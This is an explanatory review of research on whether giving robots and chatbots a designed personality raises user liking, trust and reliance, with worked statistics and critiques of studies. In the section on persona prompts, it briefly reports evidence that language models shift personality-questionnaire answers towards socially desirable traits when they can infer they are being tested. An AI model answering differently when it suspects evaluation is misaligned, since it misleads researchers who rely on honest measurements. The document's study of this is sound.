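# Does giving social robots and chatbots a personality raise user trust and reliance? The evidence and its weaknesses

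## What personality, trust and reliance mean when the partner is a machine

A designed personality is a consistent way of speaking and behaving that makers give a machine so that users perceive stable traits in it. Makers of social robots (robots meant to deal with people in homes, clinics or shops) and chatbots (programs that converse in text or speech) design them to seem friendly, outgoing, careful or empathic, for example, hoping that people will accept the machine, trust it and feel close to it. Researchers have tested whether this works for about twenty years. Robert, Alahmad and colleagues (2020) counted 84 separate studies of physical robots alone, published between 2005 and 2017, in *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions*. The results are hard to combine, partly because researchers use the same few words for quite different outcomes.

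*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) illustrates these differences with an experiment in which 199 people answered six hard multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. Every participant saw three correct and three incorrect chatbot answers. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. One group read the chatbot's answers in neutral prose. The other group read the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the top, emotional words and emojis in the middle, and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further at the end. Participants in both groups could search the web or ask another chatbot.

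When the chatbot was wrong, people with the cheerful version had about twice the odds of choosing its answer (p = 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about three times in a hundred if style made no difference). This evidence is modest, because Yazan and colleagues ran nine regression models that included the chatbot's style, and this was the only one in which style had a significant effect at the usual 0.05 threshold. They stress that the effect appeared for wrong answers, but the estimate for correct answers was nearly the same size and narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.057). It therefore seems safer to say that cheerfulness may have raised agreement in general.

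A participant in the cheerful group may enjoy the exchange, which is liking. She may say she would use such an assistant again, which is acceptance. Researchers usually measure acceptance by questionnaire, as attitude, enjoyment, perceived usefulness or intention to use. She may tick a high number when asked how far she trusts the chatbot, which is her rated trust. If she then picks "Asian elephants" because the chatbot did, she has relied on it. She may also come away feeling connected and understood, which is emotional closeness. Any of these five can increase without the others. One actual participant complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

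Another outcome is dependence, a lasting need or craving for the machine that exceeds the benefit the user gets from it or that harms the user. A twenty-minute quiz is too short to show it.

Researchers often don't distinguish between these concepts. In the review by Robert and colleagues, the largest group of outcomes, "effectiveness" (31.5%), includes both liking and attachment. Trust or confidence in the robot accounts for 26.3%, and acceptance and compliance with the robot's advice for 15.7% each. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), an experiment with community health workers, "trust" is the share of the chatbot's advice that the workers followed, which is reliance by the definitions above. "Personality increases trust" can therefore refer to questionnaire answers in one paper and medical decisions in another.

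### What counts as a designed personality

Much of the robot literature is about the user's personality rather than the robot's. Robert and colleagues found 34 articles on the effects of the user's personality, such as whether outgoing people trust robots more. Such findings help predict who will take to a robot, but they don't show whether a maker gains anything by making the robot outgoing. Other studies look at the match between the user's personality and the robot's, which is a separate question.

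A designed personality also differs from a momentary emotion. A robot that plays a sad tone after dropping a cup displays an emotion once, but one that responds gently to every mishap for weeks gives its user reason to see it as gentle. Politeness is different from both because it is a social rule that a reserved assistant and a bubbly one can both follow. The cheerful chatbot in the quiz is a borderline case. Its style was consistent over six answers, but praise, emojis and a friendly sign-off amount to a rather limited personality.

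Appearance needs the most care with robots, because a robot's body shapes impressions before it has done anything. In *Calm beats cute*, a study of designs for a breathing companion robot, people gave an animal-like version a mean warmth rating of 4.12 and a machine-like version 2.35. If an experimenter gives the animal-like robot a friendly voice and the machine-like one a flat voice, they can't tell whether the voice or the body changed people's responses. An avatar or a human name can have the same effect in a text chatbot. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) therefore measures how human a text chatbot seems in three separate respects: its appearance, its capacities (to think, choose, feel and communicate) and its personality.

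The Big Five, one of psychologists' two common vocabularies for personality traits, are openness (being imaginative and curious), conscientiousness (being careful and deliberate), extraversion (being outgoing, talkative and assertive), agreeableness (being cooperative and friendly) and emotional stability (being calm and secure, the opposite of neuroticism). More than 89% of the articles in the robot review used at least one of these traits, and all of those articles included extraversion. Extraversion is probably the easiest trait to put into a machine, since volume, speed and talkativeness are all settings. The Big Five describe people, but when applied to a machine they describe the impression it makes on users and need not imply that it has an inner life.

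The concepts of warmth and competence come from research on how people judge strangers. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) describe warmth as a judgment of whether the other is friend or foe, and competence as a judgment of whether the other can act on their intentions. Questionnaires measure both with adjectives. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, for example, people rated a robot's warmth with words such as friendly, sincere and good-natured, and its competence with words such as capable, efficient and skilful.

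Experimenters use "warmth" to mean both good intentions and a friendly tone, though a partner can have one without the other. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had 400 people play a money game in which a player sends some of ten tokens to a partner, the experimenter triples the sum, and the partner decides how much to return. They described the "warm" AI player as a partner who wants what's best for you and the "cold" one as an opponent who wants what's best for itself. People sent 6.32 tokens to the warm AI and 3.47 to the cold one. The gap is large, but the descriptions differed in the AI's stated goals, and it is sensible to send less to a declared opponent. The result therefore doesn't show that a friendly tone, such as using emojis, raises trust.

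### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a choice

The standard account comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems such as autopilots and navigation systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and it treats reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because it takes more effort than it saves.

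In the quiz, trust and reliance could differ in either direction. Someone who thinks highly of the chatbot may still pick dolphins after reading three web pages that name them, so she trusts the chatbot but doesn't rely on it. Someone who thinks chatbots are mostly useless may know nothing about mirrors and animals, and accept the chatbot's answer of elephants as a guess. There is also weak evidence of this difference in the data. The regression behind the doubled odds included each person's trust in chatbots, so the estimate compares people with similar trust. The evidence is weak because participants rated chatbots in general, after the quiz, and nobody asked how much they trusted this one.

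Cleaner evidence comes from machines with no personality at all. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people judge whether images held more blue or more orange squares, with advice from an automated aid. For half of them the aid's accuracy climbed from 50% to 100%, and for the others it fell from 100% to 50%. Rated trust stayed flat in both groups. Yet the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer drifted up in one group and down in the other. The difference between the two trends was clear (p < 0.001), although neither trend was significant alone. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the wider literature and found that the correlation across people between trusting automation and using its advice is on average quite low. They also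 found that better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it changed behaviour. (Both papers say "dependence" for what is here reliance, a usage worth remembering, since the same word in research on companion chatbots means something closer to craving.)

Over-trust is trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its good advice. Someone who chooses elephants because the chatbot said so is over-relying on it, whatever they feel about it. Observers also can't easily infer trust from what people do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 489,283 replies that real users typed after a chatbot's answer, and they count a user as "accepting" when the user carries on without a visible check or challenge. Such a user may be convinced, or may have checked the answer elsewhere.

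### The chain from manner to attachment

Designers who give a machine a personality assume a chain of effects. The machine's behavior is supposed to make users perceive a personality in it, and that impression leads them to attribute human qualities to it, which is called anthropomorphism. Users then trust the machine because it seems human, rely on it because they trust it, and become attached to it over time. Anthropomorphism happens in the user, and psychologists have several theories of why. Human-like design refers to the features that designers add to prompt it, such as a name, a face or small talk, and these can fail to do so.

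Each link needs its own test, because evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, asked 58 people to converse with a chatbot whose instructions set its warmth and its competence at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no detectable effect on them. Competence had the larger effect on rated trust, raising it by 2.31 points, compared with 0.60 for warmth. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a chatbot instructed to be barely competent is not much help. Still, trust depended mostly on a trait that did not detectably make the chatbot seem more human, which fits poorly with the idea that seeming human leads to trust.

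In another experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city whose experts recommended a special budget for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants approved or rejected the budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The arguments were the same for everyone, but for some people the assistant added greetings, praise and emojis. Those people found the assistant warmer, but they didn't trust or follow it detectably more. With either style, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it. When the assistant did not also tailor its explanations to the user's background, the warm style lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven points less, on a 100-point scale, than the neutral style did.

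In that study, participants who considered themselves more literate about AI rated the assistant's competence as less trustworthy but relied on it more. Attitude and choice therefore differed again, this time with a chatbot. People also rated even the neutral assistant above the midpoint for warmth, as they did in the quiz. Modern chatbots are friendly by default, so an experiment on warmth today tends to compare a warm chatbot with a slightly warmer one, and a weak result may reflect that small contrast.

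The last link, from reliance to attachment, looks the weakest on its face. People can grow fond of a robot that never advises them, and they rely on navigation software every day without growing attached to it. Closeness may come directly from the perceived personality, without depending on trust in the machine's advice.

### Reading the numbers

Studies in this field report their results as effect sizes, which the quiz experiment can illustrate. After the quiz, participants rated how warm the chatbot had seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. This was a manipulation check, which tests whether people perceived the difference the experimenters meant to create. The mean rating was 5.66 for the warm version and 4.78 for the neutral one, with standard deviations (the typical spread of individual ratings around the mean) of 1.04 and 1.24.

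The effect size d is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. Here the difference is 0.88 and the combined standard deviation about 1.14, so

d = 0.88 / 1.14 ≈ 0.77.

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one with the warm chatbot will have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, assuming bell-shaped ratings. This d is for perceived warmth and should not be quoted as the effect of warmth on trust or reliance. Papers also differ in which standard deviation they use to calculate d. The robot ratings in *Calm beats cute* give a d of nearly 2.0 by the method above, but the paper reports 1.46, probably because the same people rated every version and the paper used a different measure of spread.

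A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated an effect. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With roughly 100 people in each group, the interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.48 to 1.06. With 20 in each group, it would run from about 0.13 to 1.41, or from trivial to very large. Intervals also help readers avoid mistaking "no detectable effect" for "no effect". In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues estimated the standardised effect of warmth on reliance at −0.04, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.12, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

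The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures go together across people, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.77 converts to an r of about 0.36. In a long causal chain, the correlation between the first and last steps can be very small even when each link is fairly strong. If each of the five links from designed manner to attachment had an r of 0.5, and the first step affected the last only through the steps between, the correlation from end to end would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. Almost no experiment is large enough to detect a correlation that small.

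Heterogeneity matters once someone pools several studies in a meta-analysis. Suppose two further experiments of the same size as the quiz found d = 0.47 and d = 0.17 (both figures are invented). The average of the three is 0.47. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, which is the typical amount by which chance alone would throw it off, and the three lie further apart than that would lead one to expect. The usual statistic, Q, adds up the squared distances from the average, each divided by the squared standard error:

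Q = (0.30² + 0² + 0.30²) / 0.15² = 8.

With three studies, chance alone would produce a Q of about 2, one less than the number of studies. I² is the share of Q beyond that:

I² = (8 − 2) / 8 = 75%.

About three quarters of the variation between these results comes from something other than chance, such as different machines, tasks or questionnaires, and the average of 0.47 may describe none of the three situations well. But I² is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how far apart the results are. If each study had been ten times as large and found the same three values, I² would be about 98%.

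## How a robot or chatbot is given a personality

To give a robot or chatbot a personality, designers usually choose the traits, decide which cues should express them, make the machine produce those cues at suitable moments, and test whether people perceive the intended traits. Experiments on "extraverted" machines can produce different results simply because their designers built extraversion in different ways.

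### From traits to cues

Designers tend to pick traits that people can notice quickly. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment with search assistants, used extraversion and conscientiousness because both are fairly visible in short written exchanges. Nardelli, Landolfi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Universal Concept of Artificial Personality*, gave a robotic arm these two traits and agreeableness, since earlier research suggested that people can identify only these three in humanoid robots. They describe a personality as a sum of the three traits:

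personality = w₁ × conscientiousness + w₂ × extraversion + w₃ × agreeableness

Each weight runs from −1 to +1, and 0 is neutral. An arm with weights of 1, 0 and −1 should seem careful, neither outgoing nor shy, and rude.

Designers then have to turn the weights into something people can see or hear. According to Robert and colleagues, robot designers mostly change behaviour: gestures, movement patterns, facial expressions, gaze, wording and the speed of the voice. *Come Closer* (2023) describes a robot receptionist whose designers used volume, pitch, tempo and choice of words to make it extraverted or introverted, to see how near people would stand. One cue can affect several traits. In experiments reported in *MuMMER* (2019), the size and speed of a robot's gestures changed how extraverted and how neurotic it seemed to people.

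An arm has no face and can't look at anyone, so Nardelli and colleagues used its words, its movements and its choice of actions:

| Trait | High setting | Low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Excited, talkative wording; large, fast gestures; jokes | Reserved wording; small, slow gestures; hiding the gripper behind the arm |
| Agreeableness | Polite, empathic wording; compliments; moving closer to the person | Rude, competitive wording; threatening moves; taking the person's turn |
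| Conscientiousness | Precise wording; direct movements; placing blocks correctly | Distracted wording; random movements and pauses; placing blocks wrongly |

Some of these cues, such as the size of a gesture, are only matters of manner. But an arm that places blocks wrongly is making a mistake, which gives anyone reason to trust it less.

### Scripts and behaviour generators

The oldest method is to write all the behaviour in advance. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Völkel and colleagues wrote extraverted, neutral and introverted versions of the same chatbot dialogue. The versions contained identical information but differed in length, emojis, exclamation marks and how much the chatbot disclosed about itself. A script gives the experimenter full control over what participants read, but it can't easily accommodate unexpected remarks. Most scripted studies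 have compared only the two extremes of a trait, and introversion has proved hard to convey through text alone.

Nardelli and colleagues instead fed the trait weights to a program that generates behaviour. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) receives the weights and the next action, such as picking up a block, and returns settings for volume, wording and movement. The arm moves at its maximum speed when the velocity setting is "high" and at half that speed when it is "low". A second program selects the next action. It keeps a comfort score for each trait, and ordinary game moves reduce that score. When the program predicts that the score will fall below a threshold, it inserts an action typical of the trait. An extraverted arm, for example, might tell a joke. The stronger the trait, the more often this happens. The system also reads the person's facial expression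 after each such action and becomes less likely to repeat one that had the wrong effect.

This method can produce graded combinations of traits, and the same weights can drive another robot. But the experimenter gives up some control, because two participants with the same "personality" may see different actions.

In a test of the arm, 48 people each played three short games in which they and the arm filled a board with Lego blocks. The arm spoke to half of them, and for the others it only moved and made sounds. Without speech, people gave the agreeable arm 3.50 out of 5 for agreeableness and the disagreeable one 3.00 (p = 0.04). With speech, the ratings were 3.40 and 1.92, so speech made the disagreeable arm seem much less agreeable but did not make the agreeable one seem more so. People could recognise conscientiousness without speech (4.08 against 2.83), as expected, since the careless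 arm puts blocks in the wrong places. Each participant also met both ends of every trait, which makes differences easier to notice than in a study where each person meets only one robot.

When the arm spoke, changing its agreeableness moved ratings of agreeableness by 1.48 points, but it also moved ratings of emotional stability by 1.34. An experimenter who found different results with the two versions of the arm could therefore attribute the difference equally well to either trait.

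### Written instructions and fine-tuning

Most chatbot designers now tell a language model how to behave in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user normally doesn't see. Rahman and Desai wrote two texts for every trait at each of three levels. One describes a character ("You...", followed by adjectives), and the other gives rules of style, for instance on tone, hedging and punctuation. Five traits at three levels allow 3⁵ = 243 personalities. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fill in a 20-item personality questionnaire under each one, and 1,122 of the 1,215 trait scores (92.3%) fell in the intended band. All 93 misses were among the 405 scores meant to be medium, so the success rate was about 77% at that level and 100% at the extremes. The misses were small, but it seems harder to make a model moderately outgoing than very outgoing.

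One weakness of this check is that a model that has just read "you are talkative" may only be repeating its instructions when it agrees that it is talkative. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also cites evidence that models shift their questionnaire answers towards socially desirable traits when they can infer that someone is testing them. Trust depends on the user's impression, but the 150 people who later planned a trip with a low, medium or high version rated its intelligence, likeability and four other qualities, not its Big Five traits. Their comments suggest that at least some noticed the difference. One found the low version "a little flat" and another likened the high one to a "teenage cheerleader".

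A chatbot without such an instruction isn't neutral either. A study described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) compared the self-descriptions of seven language models with those of 70 people. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Self-descriptions are weak evidence for the reason just given, but human readers of the texts also scored the models higher than the people on every trait examined. Several of those models are old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

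Designers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the desired manner. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot replies as if they came from someone's closest and most supportive friend, while keeping the facts. They then had it strip the warmth out again to create a cold version, and checked 100 of the rewritten pairs by hand. Fine-tuning builds the manner into the model, so it doesn't depend on an instruction at the top of the conversation. It costs more, however, and most researchers use commercial models whose parameters they can't change. It may also alter more than tone, including how often the model is right. (A newer technique adjusts the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, without any retraining.)

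### Drift, and letting users choose

A personality set by instructions can fade as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds. They suggest that the conversation gradually outweighs the instructions, which make up a shrinking share of the text the model is working from.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The researchers told each model to play one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and measured its behaviour at ten points. The models gradually behaved less like the character and more as they do when given no character to play. This happened faster in conversations made up of practical requests, such as recipes and travel plans, than in interviews about the character.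 The study used prepared questions instead of live users, and playing HAL is a bigger departure from a model's usual manner than being slightly warmer. Still, many people use chatbots for practical requests.

The default manner can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several kinds of topic, with no personality instruction. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A designer who wants a companion to remain gentle with a distressed user therefore can't rely on the default manner, and a check made before the first message gives little evidence of how the model will behave by the thirtieth.

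Some designers let users choose the personality. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders, among them decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and "serviceability", each with five positions. The program sent the current settings to the model with every message, which probably also limits drift. Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a leadership problem, and could move one slider after each exchange. They mostly left engagement and decency alone, and moved neuroticism, instability and subservience the furthest.

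A quarter of the participants said the sliders had little effect. One found it hard to imagine what all eight settings would produce together. Participants had little chance to learn how the sliders worked, because each task allowed only six exchanges and they could make only one change at a time.

Participants rated their trust at 3.57 out of 5 before the study and 3.85 afterwards (p < 0.001). The rise may not come from being able to choose a personality, because the first rating was about automated systems in general and the second was about this chatbot. Nobody used the same chatbot without sliders, and a pleasant hour with any competent model might have raised the rating just as much. Free choice also makes personalities harder to compare, because people who choose a blunt chatbot probably differ from those who choose a gentle one.

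### The Hamburg drawing game

In *Robots with Attitudes*, Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) at the University of Hamburg took one robot through all four steps and had people check its personality twice. They wanted to know whether an agreeable robot is more likeable, and whether it makes people more motivated or better at a shared task. They instructed Vicuna, an open-source language model, to act as either an agreeable or a non-agreeable art teacher.

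In an online pre-study, each of 66 people read one of two conversations in which the chatbot tried to guess a word that someone had in mind. The agreeable chatbot asked polite, relevant questions, while the other made snarky comments and showed little interest. Readers rated the agreeable chatbot 5.00 for agreeableness on a seven-point scale and the other 2.38. But they also rated the agreeable chatbot as more conscientious (5.50 against 4.33), more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33) and more intelligent. Each personality had only one conversation, so some of these differences may come from the particular conversations.

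For the main study, Becker and colleagues gave the two personalities to NICO, a humanoid robot, and analysed data from 63 people, 30 with the agreeable robot and 33 with the non-agreeable one. In each of 12 rounds, the participant had 30 seconds to sketch an object on a trackpad while the robot commented and guessed, and the two could chat afterwards. When it guessed correctly, the agreeable robot raised its arms, gave a thumbs-up and showed a happy face. The non-agreeable robot only nodded after a correct guess, and after a wrong one it put its hand to its face and looked angry.

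A separate image-recognition program supplied the robot's final guess in both groups. This is a particular strength of the design because it made the rude robot no worse at recognising images. Participants filled in the questionnaires after the last round.

| Outcome | Agreeable | Non-agreeable | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreeableness (1–7) | 4.70 | 2.70 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived emotional stability (1–7) | 5.33 | 3.45 | < 0.001 |
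| Likeability (1–5) | 3.80 | 2.48 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived safety (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.14 | 0.039 |
| Drawings guessed, out of 12 | 6.60 | 6.39 | 0.52 |
| Time with the robot | 15 min 31 s | 17 min 9 s | 0.46 |

The effect on likeability is very large (d of about 1.4). None of the five motivation scales (interest, competence, choice, pressure and relatedness) showed a significant difference. People spent slightly longer with the rude robot, though that difference could easily be chance. Task scores hardly differed, but the groups were small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.8 drawings fewer to 1.2 more with the agreeable robot, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

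The comparison between randomly assigned robots is the better test of whether agreeableness helps, and it showed no detectable benefit. The abstract's more optimistic suggestion that an agreeable and open robot "can enhance task performance" is based on a correlation. People who rated the robot as more agreeable tended to score higher (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.25), but they gave those ratings after the game. A participant whose drawings the robot kept recognising may well have found it nicer for that reason.

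Becker and colleagues didn't measure trust. Their closest measure was perceived safety, but a person can feel safe beside a robot without believing its guesses, and no participant had to decide whether to follow its advice. The study is good evidence that people perceive and like an agreeable robot, but it doesn't show whether they would trust or rely on one.

### Separating manner from competence

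In the Hamburg study, as with the arm, changing agreeableness changed perceived emotional stability about as much as perceived agreeableness (d of roughly 1.4 and 1.5). In the pre-study, the non-agreeable chatbot also seemed less intelligent. Becker and colleagues suggest that its indifference and lack of cooperation made it look as if it hadn't understood the task. The main difficulty in designing such experiments is that a friendlier machine usually also writes more, offers more help, praises the user and seems to try harder. If people trust it more, any of these could be the reason.

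Trait descriptions often mix personality with competence. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* instructs its conscientious assistant to be structured and reason methodically, and its extraverted one to take the initiative and follow up. Either instruction could improve the assistance. But in tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models playing a character followed other instructions less accurately than the same models without one. A designed personality could therefore lower trust by making the chatbot less capable, even if users don't object to its manner.

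The two experiments by Yazan and colleagues come closer to isolating manner. For the quiz, they generated the neutral answers first and had the warm chatbot rewrite them. For the flood-barrier experiment, they fixed both the arguments and the layout of each reply: a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing sentence.

The warm answers were still easier to read, and when the analysis took length and readability into account, the effect of warmth on people's confidence in the experts was no longer significant. That doesn't prove that readability caused the effect, since warmth and readability changed together. Warmth also included praise in both experiments, and people may respond to a compliment whatever they think of the personality behind it.

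A cleaner experiment would use the same set of answers throughout and change only their tone. Suppose a station robot tells a traveller that the 7:40 from platform 2 reaches the airport at 8:25. The warm version can add "Happy to help!" and "Have a lovely trip!", but it shouldn't mention that the 7:55 is less crowded, because that would improve the advice. The neutral version needs a few extra words that carry no information, to match the warm version's length. Both robots should have the same body, sound equally sure of the departure time, answer after the same delay, ask the same number of questions and make errors at the same rate. An experimenter who wants to study the effect of praise should test it in a separate condition.

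Readers who don't know the purpose of the study could then confirm that the two versions contain the same facts and advice. Participants would rate the intended trait, the other four traits and the machine's competence, preferably early in the conversation and again at the end. A warm tone may by itself make people think a robot is more capable, which could raise their trust. If so, adjusting for perceived competence would remove part of the effect being studied. The experimenter should therefore hold the machine's actual competence fixed and measure perceived competence without adjusting for it.

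Some traits are hard to vary without also changing the chatbot's answers. Conscientiousness consists largely of doing careful work, so if a conscientious and a careless chatbot give identical answers, they differ only in how careful they sound. Comparing them can show whether sounding careful raises trust, but a company deciding whether to build a more careful assistant would need to let the quality of the answers vary too.

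## What robot experiments found on acceptance and trust

Few robot experiments have controlled manner as tightly as the station example would, and most have been small. To help with the small samples, *A Personable Robot* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of robot personality and acceptance. *Extroversion-Introversion Design of Social Robots* (Oberhofer, Seeber and Waizenegger, 2026) cites the team's 2022 work when it calls personality "a key predictor for robot acceptance". How much this claim tells us about trust depends on what the pooled studies counted as acceptance. An earlier meta-analysis by Esterwood's team, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), is useful here because it lists each outcome separately.

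### Robots that resemble their users

The 2021 analysis tests a popular design idea, that people accept a robot more readily when its personality is like their own. Esterwood and colleagues combined 13 studies with 980 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between matching and acceptance, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.43. (The interval is off-centre, probably because the team corrected it for imprecise questionnaires, which raises correlations.) This correlation corresponds to a d of about 0.5, a medium effect. But results varied considerably between studies. Q was 42.1, compared with about 12 expected from chance alone, and I² was 71%. A designer who builds a matched robot therefore can't count on a gain close to the average.

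The team lists 24 outcomes from 17 studies as kinds of acceptance, so not all of them went into the average. The six counted as "intention to use" are all preferences, mostly for a similar robot over a dissimilar one, and someone can prefer one of two robots without wanting either. Two of the "attitude" outcomes record whether people perceived the robot's personality as similar to theirs, which is closer to a manipulation check than to acceptance. Only three outcomes count as "trust": a trust rating, a safety rating, and the total time people spent taking part. No study recorded whether anyone went on to use a robot. The figure of 0.24 therefore mostly reflects liking and preference, and provides very little evidence about trust.

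Matching can also seem to work when it doesn't. Suppose that everyone, whatever their own personality, rates an outgoing robot 5 and a reserved one 4, and that 30 of 40 participants are outgoing (all these figures are invented). Half of the outgoing people and half of the reserved people meet each robot. The matched group then consists of 15 outgoing people with the outgoing robot and 5 reserved people with the reserved one, and the mismatched group is the reverse:

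matched mean = (15 × 5 + 5 × 4) / 20 = 4.75

mismatched mean = (15 × 4 + 5 × 5) / 20 = 4.25

Matching appears to add half a point in the example, although none of the users care about similarity. The proper test is whether outgoing users favour the outgoing robot by more than reserved users do. Here both groups favour it by one point, so the matching effect is zero. Experimenters who compare only matched with mismatched pairs can miss this, especially if their volunteers are mostly outgoing or mostly reserved.

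Esterwood and colleagues also looked for groups in which matching works better. They concluded that it matters for people aged 45 to 64 (r = 0.24) but not for those aged 18 to 44 (r = 0.13). A significant result in only one group is not evidence that the two differ, and the younger group's interval (−0.22 to 0.52) easily includes the older group's result. The older group's figure also comes from only two studies, though these supply 483 of the 980 participants.

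The team also compared studies by their balance of men and women. Matching had a much larger effect in five studies with a slightly uneven balance (r = 0.49) than in four with an even one (r = 0.19), and the team suggests that gender may play a part. But the five studies had 119 participants in total, about 24 each, while the four had 332, or 83 each. Study size seems at least as good an explanation, because small studies tend to report exaggerated effects whatever their gender balance.

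### Similar, opposite or suited to the job

Researchers have three main accounts of which personality people prefer in a robot. The first is that people like those who resemble them. Andrist and colleagues (2015) tested this with 40 people who solved puzzles with a humanoid robot. They expected people, particularly those with little motivation of their own, to comply for longer with the robot's requests to continue if its personality matched theirs. *Influence of User Personality Traits and Attitudes on Interactions With Social Robots* (Kabacińska, Dosso and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 56 articles, reports that people did spend longer with a robot like themselves and tended to perform better.

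This is one of the more useful matching results because it concerns what people did. The time they spent is also one of the three outcomes that Esterwood and colleagues count as trust. But someone may stay at a puzzle because she likes the company or finds it awkward to refuse a robot that keeps asking, even if she doesn't believe anything it tells her.

The second account is that opposites attract, for instance because a talkative person enjoys a quiet listener. Lee and colleagues (2006) gave 48 people 25 minutes with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and found that people responded better to a dog with a personality unlike their own. According to Mou (2020), the task was simple interaction using 17 spoken commands, and the outcomes included enjoyment, attraction to the robot as a companion and the sense of being with a social partner. The robot dog gave no advice, so the experiment is evidence about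 enjoyment and perhaps closeness, but not reliance.

The third account is that people expect a robot's personality to suit its job, as they might expect a nurse to be outgoing and a guard reserved. Tay, Jung and Park (2014) had 164 people interact with a robot that performed either health care or security tasks. Participants responded more favourably when the robot's personality fitted the stereotype of its role. Kabacińska and colleagues rate this as one of only eight high-quality studies in their review. They rate the AIBO experiment low and couldn't decide on a rating for the puzzle experiment.

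If similarity or contrast between user and robot matters, outgoing and reserved users should disagree about which robot is better. If the best personality depends on the robot's role, they should agree about any given job, and their shared preference should change with the job. The puzzle and AIBO experiments each used one kind of activity, so they can't show whether their results would hold in another role. They also differed in the robot's body, the activity and the outcomes measured, any of which could explain why one favoured similarity and the other contrast. An experiment that could separate these explanations would need outgoing and reserved users, outgoing and reserved robots, and at least two jobs. With two jobs, that makes eight groups, each with about six people if the sample matched the review's average of 46.

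Some of the other evidence is even weaker. Kabacińska and colleagues cite one experiment, in which 30 people watched a robot's gestures, as support for both similarity and contrast. They also cite Cruz-Maya and Tapus (2017), who found that extraverted women preferred an introverted robot's distance of 0.8 metres to an extraverted robot's distance of 0.6 metres. Only nine of the 26 participants in that experiment were women, so the finding is based on nine people at most.

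Matching has some support, but mainly as a way to make a robot more likeable. It's also hard to put into practice, because a robot in a shop or a hospital corridor would first have to work out each visitor's personality. A robot suited to its job could treat everyone alike, which makes Tay and colleagues' result more practical, though it comes from a single experiment with participants aged 20 to 35.

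### What users bring with them

Some people accept robots more readily than others, whatever the robot is like. Kabacińska and colleagues' review of 56 articles is the broadest evidence on this. More extraverted users tended to feel closer to robots, engage with them more and see them as more human, although one study found evidence against the last of these links. More agreeable users enjoyed the interaction more, while lonelier people accepted a robot less. In a study of 24 older adults, the more conscientious participants were less fond of a robot that behaved socially than the others were.

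The review gives the direction of these relationships but not their size. Kabacińska and colleagues judged the studies' outcomes and tasks too varied for a meta-analysis, so they turned every numerical result into a verbal statement. This makes a correlation found in 150 people look much the same as an impression formed from a handful. For example, the review's link between an avoidant attachment style (discomfort with closeness) and lower acceptance comes from three women who each lived with a robot for ten days. The reviewers rated 35 of the 56 studies as low in quality. Their search ended in November 2020, before language models made it easy for a robot to hold an open conversation, so the review's publication date makes the evidence look newer than it is.

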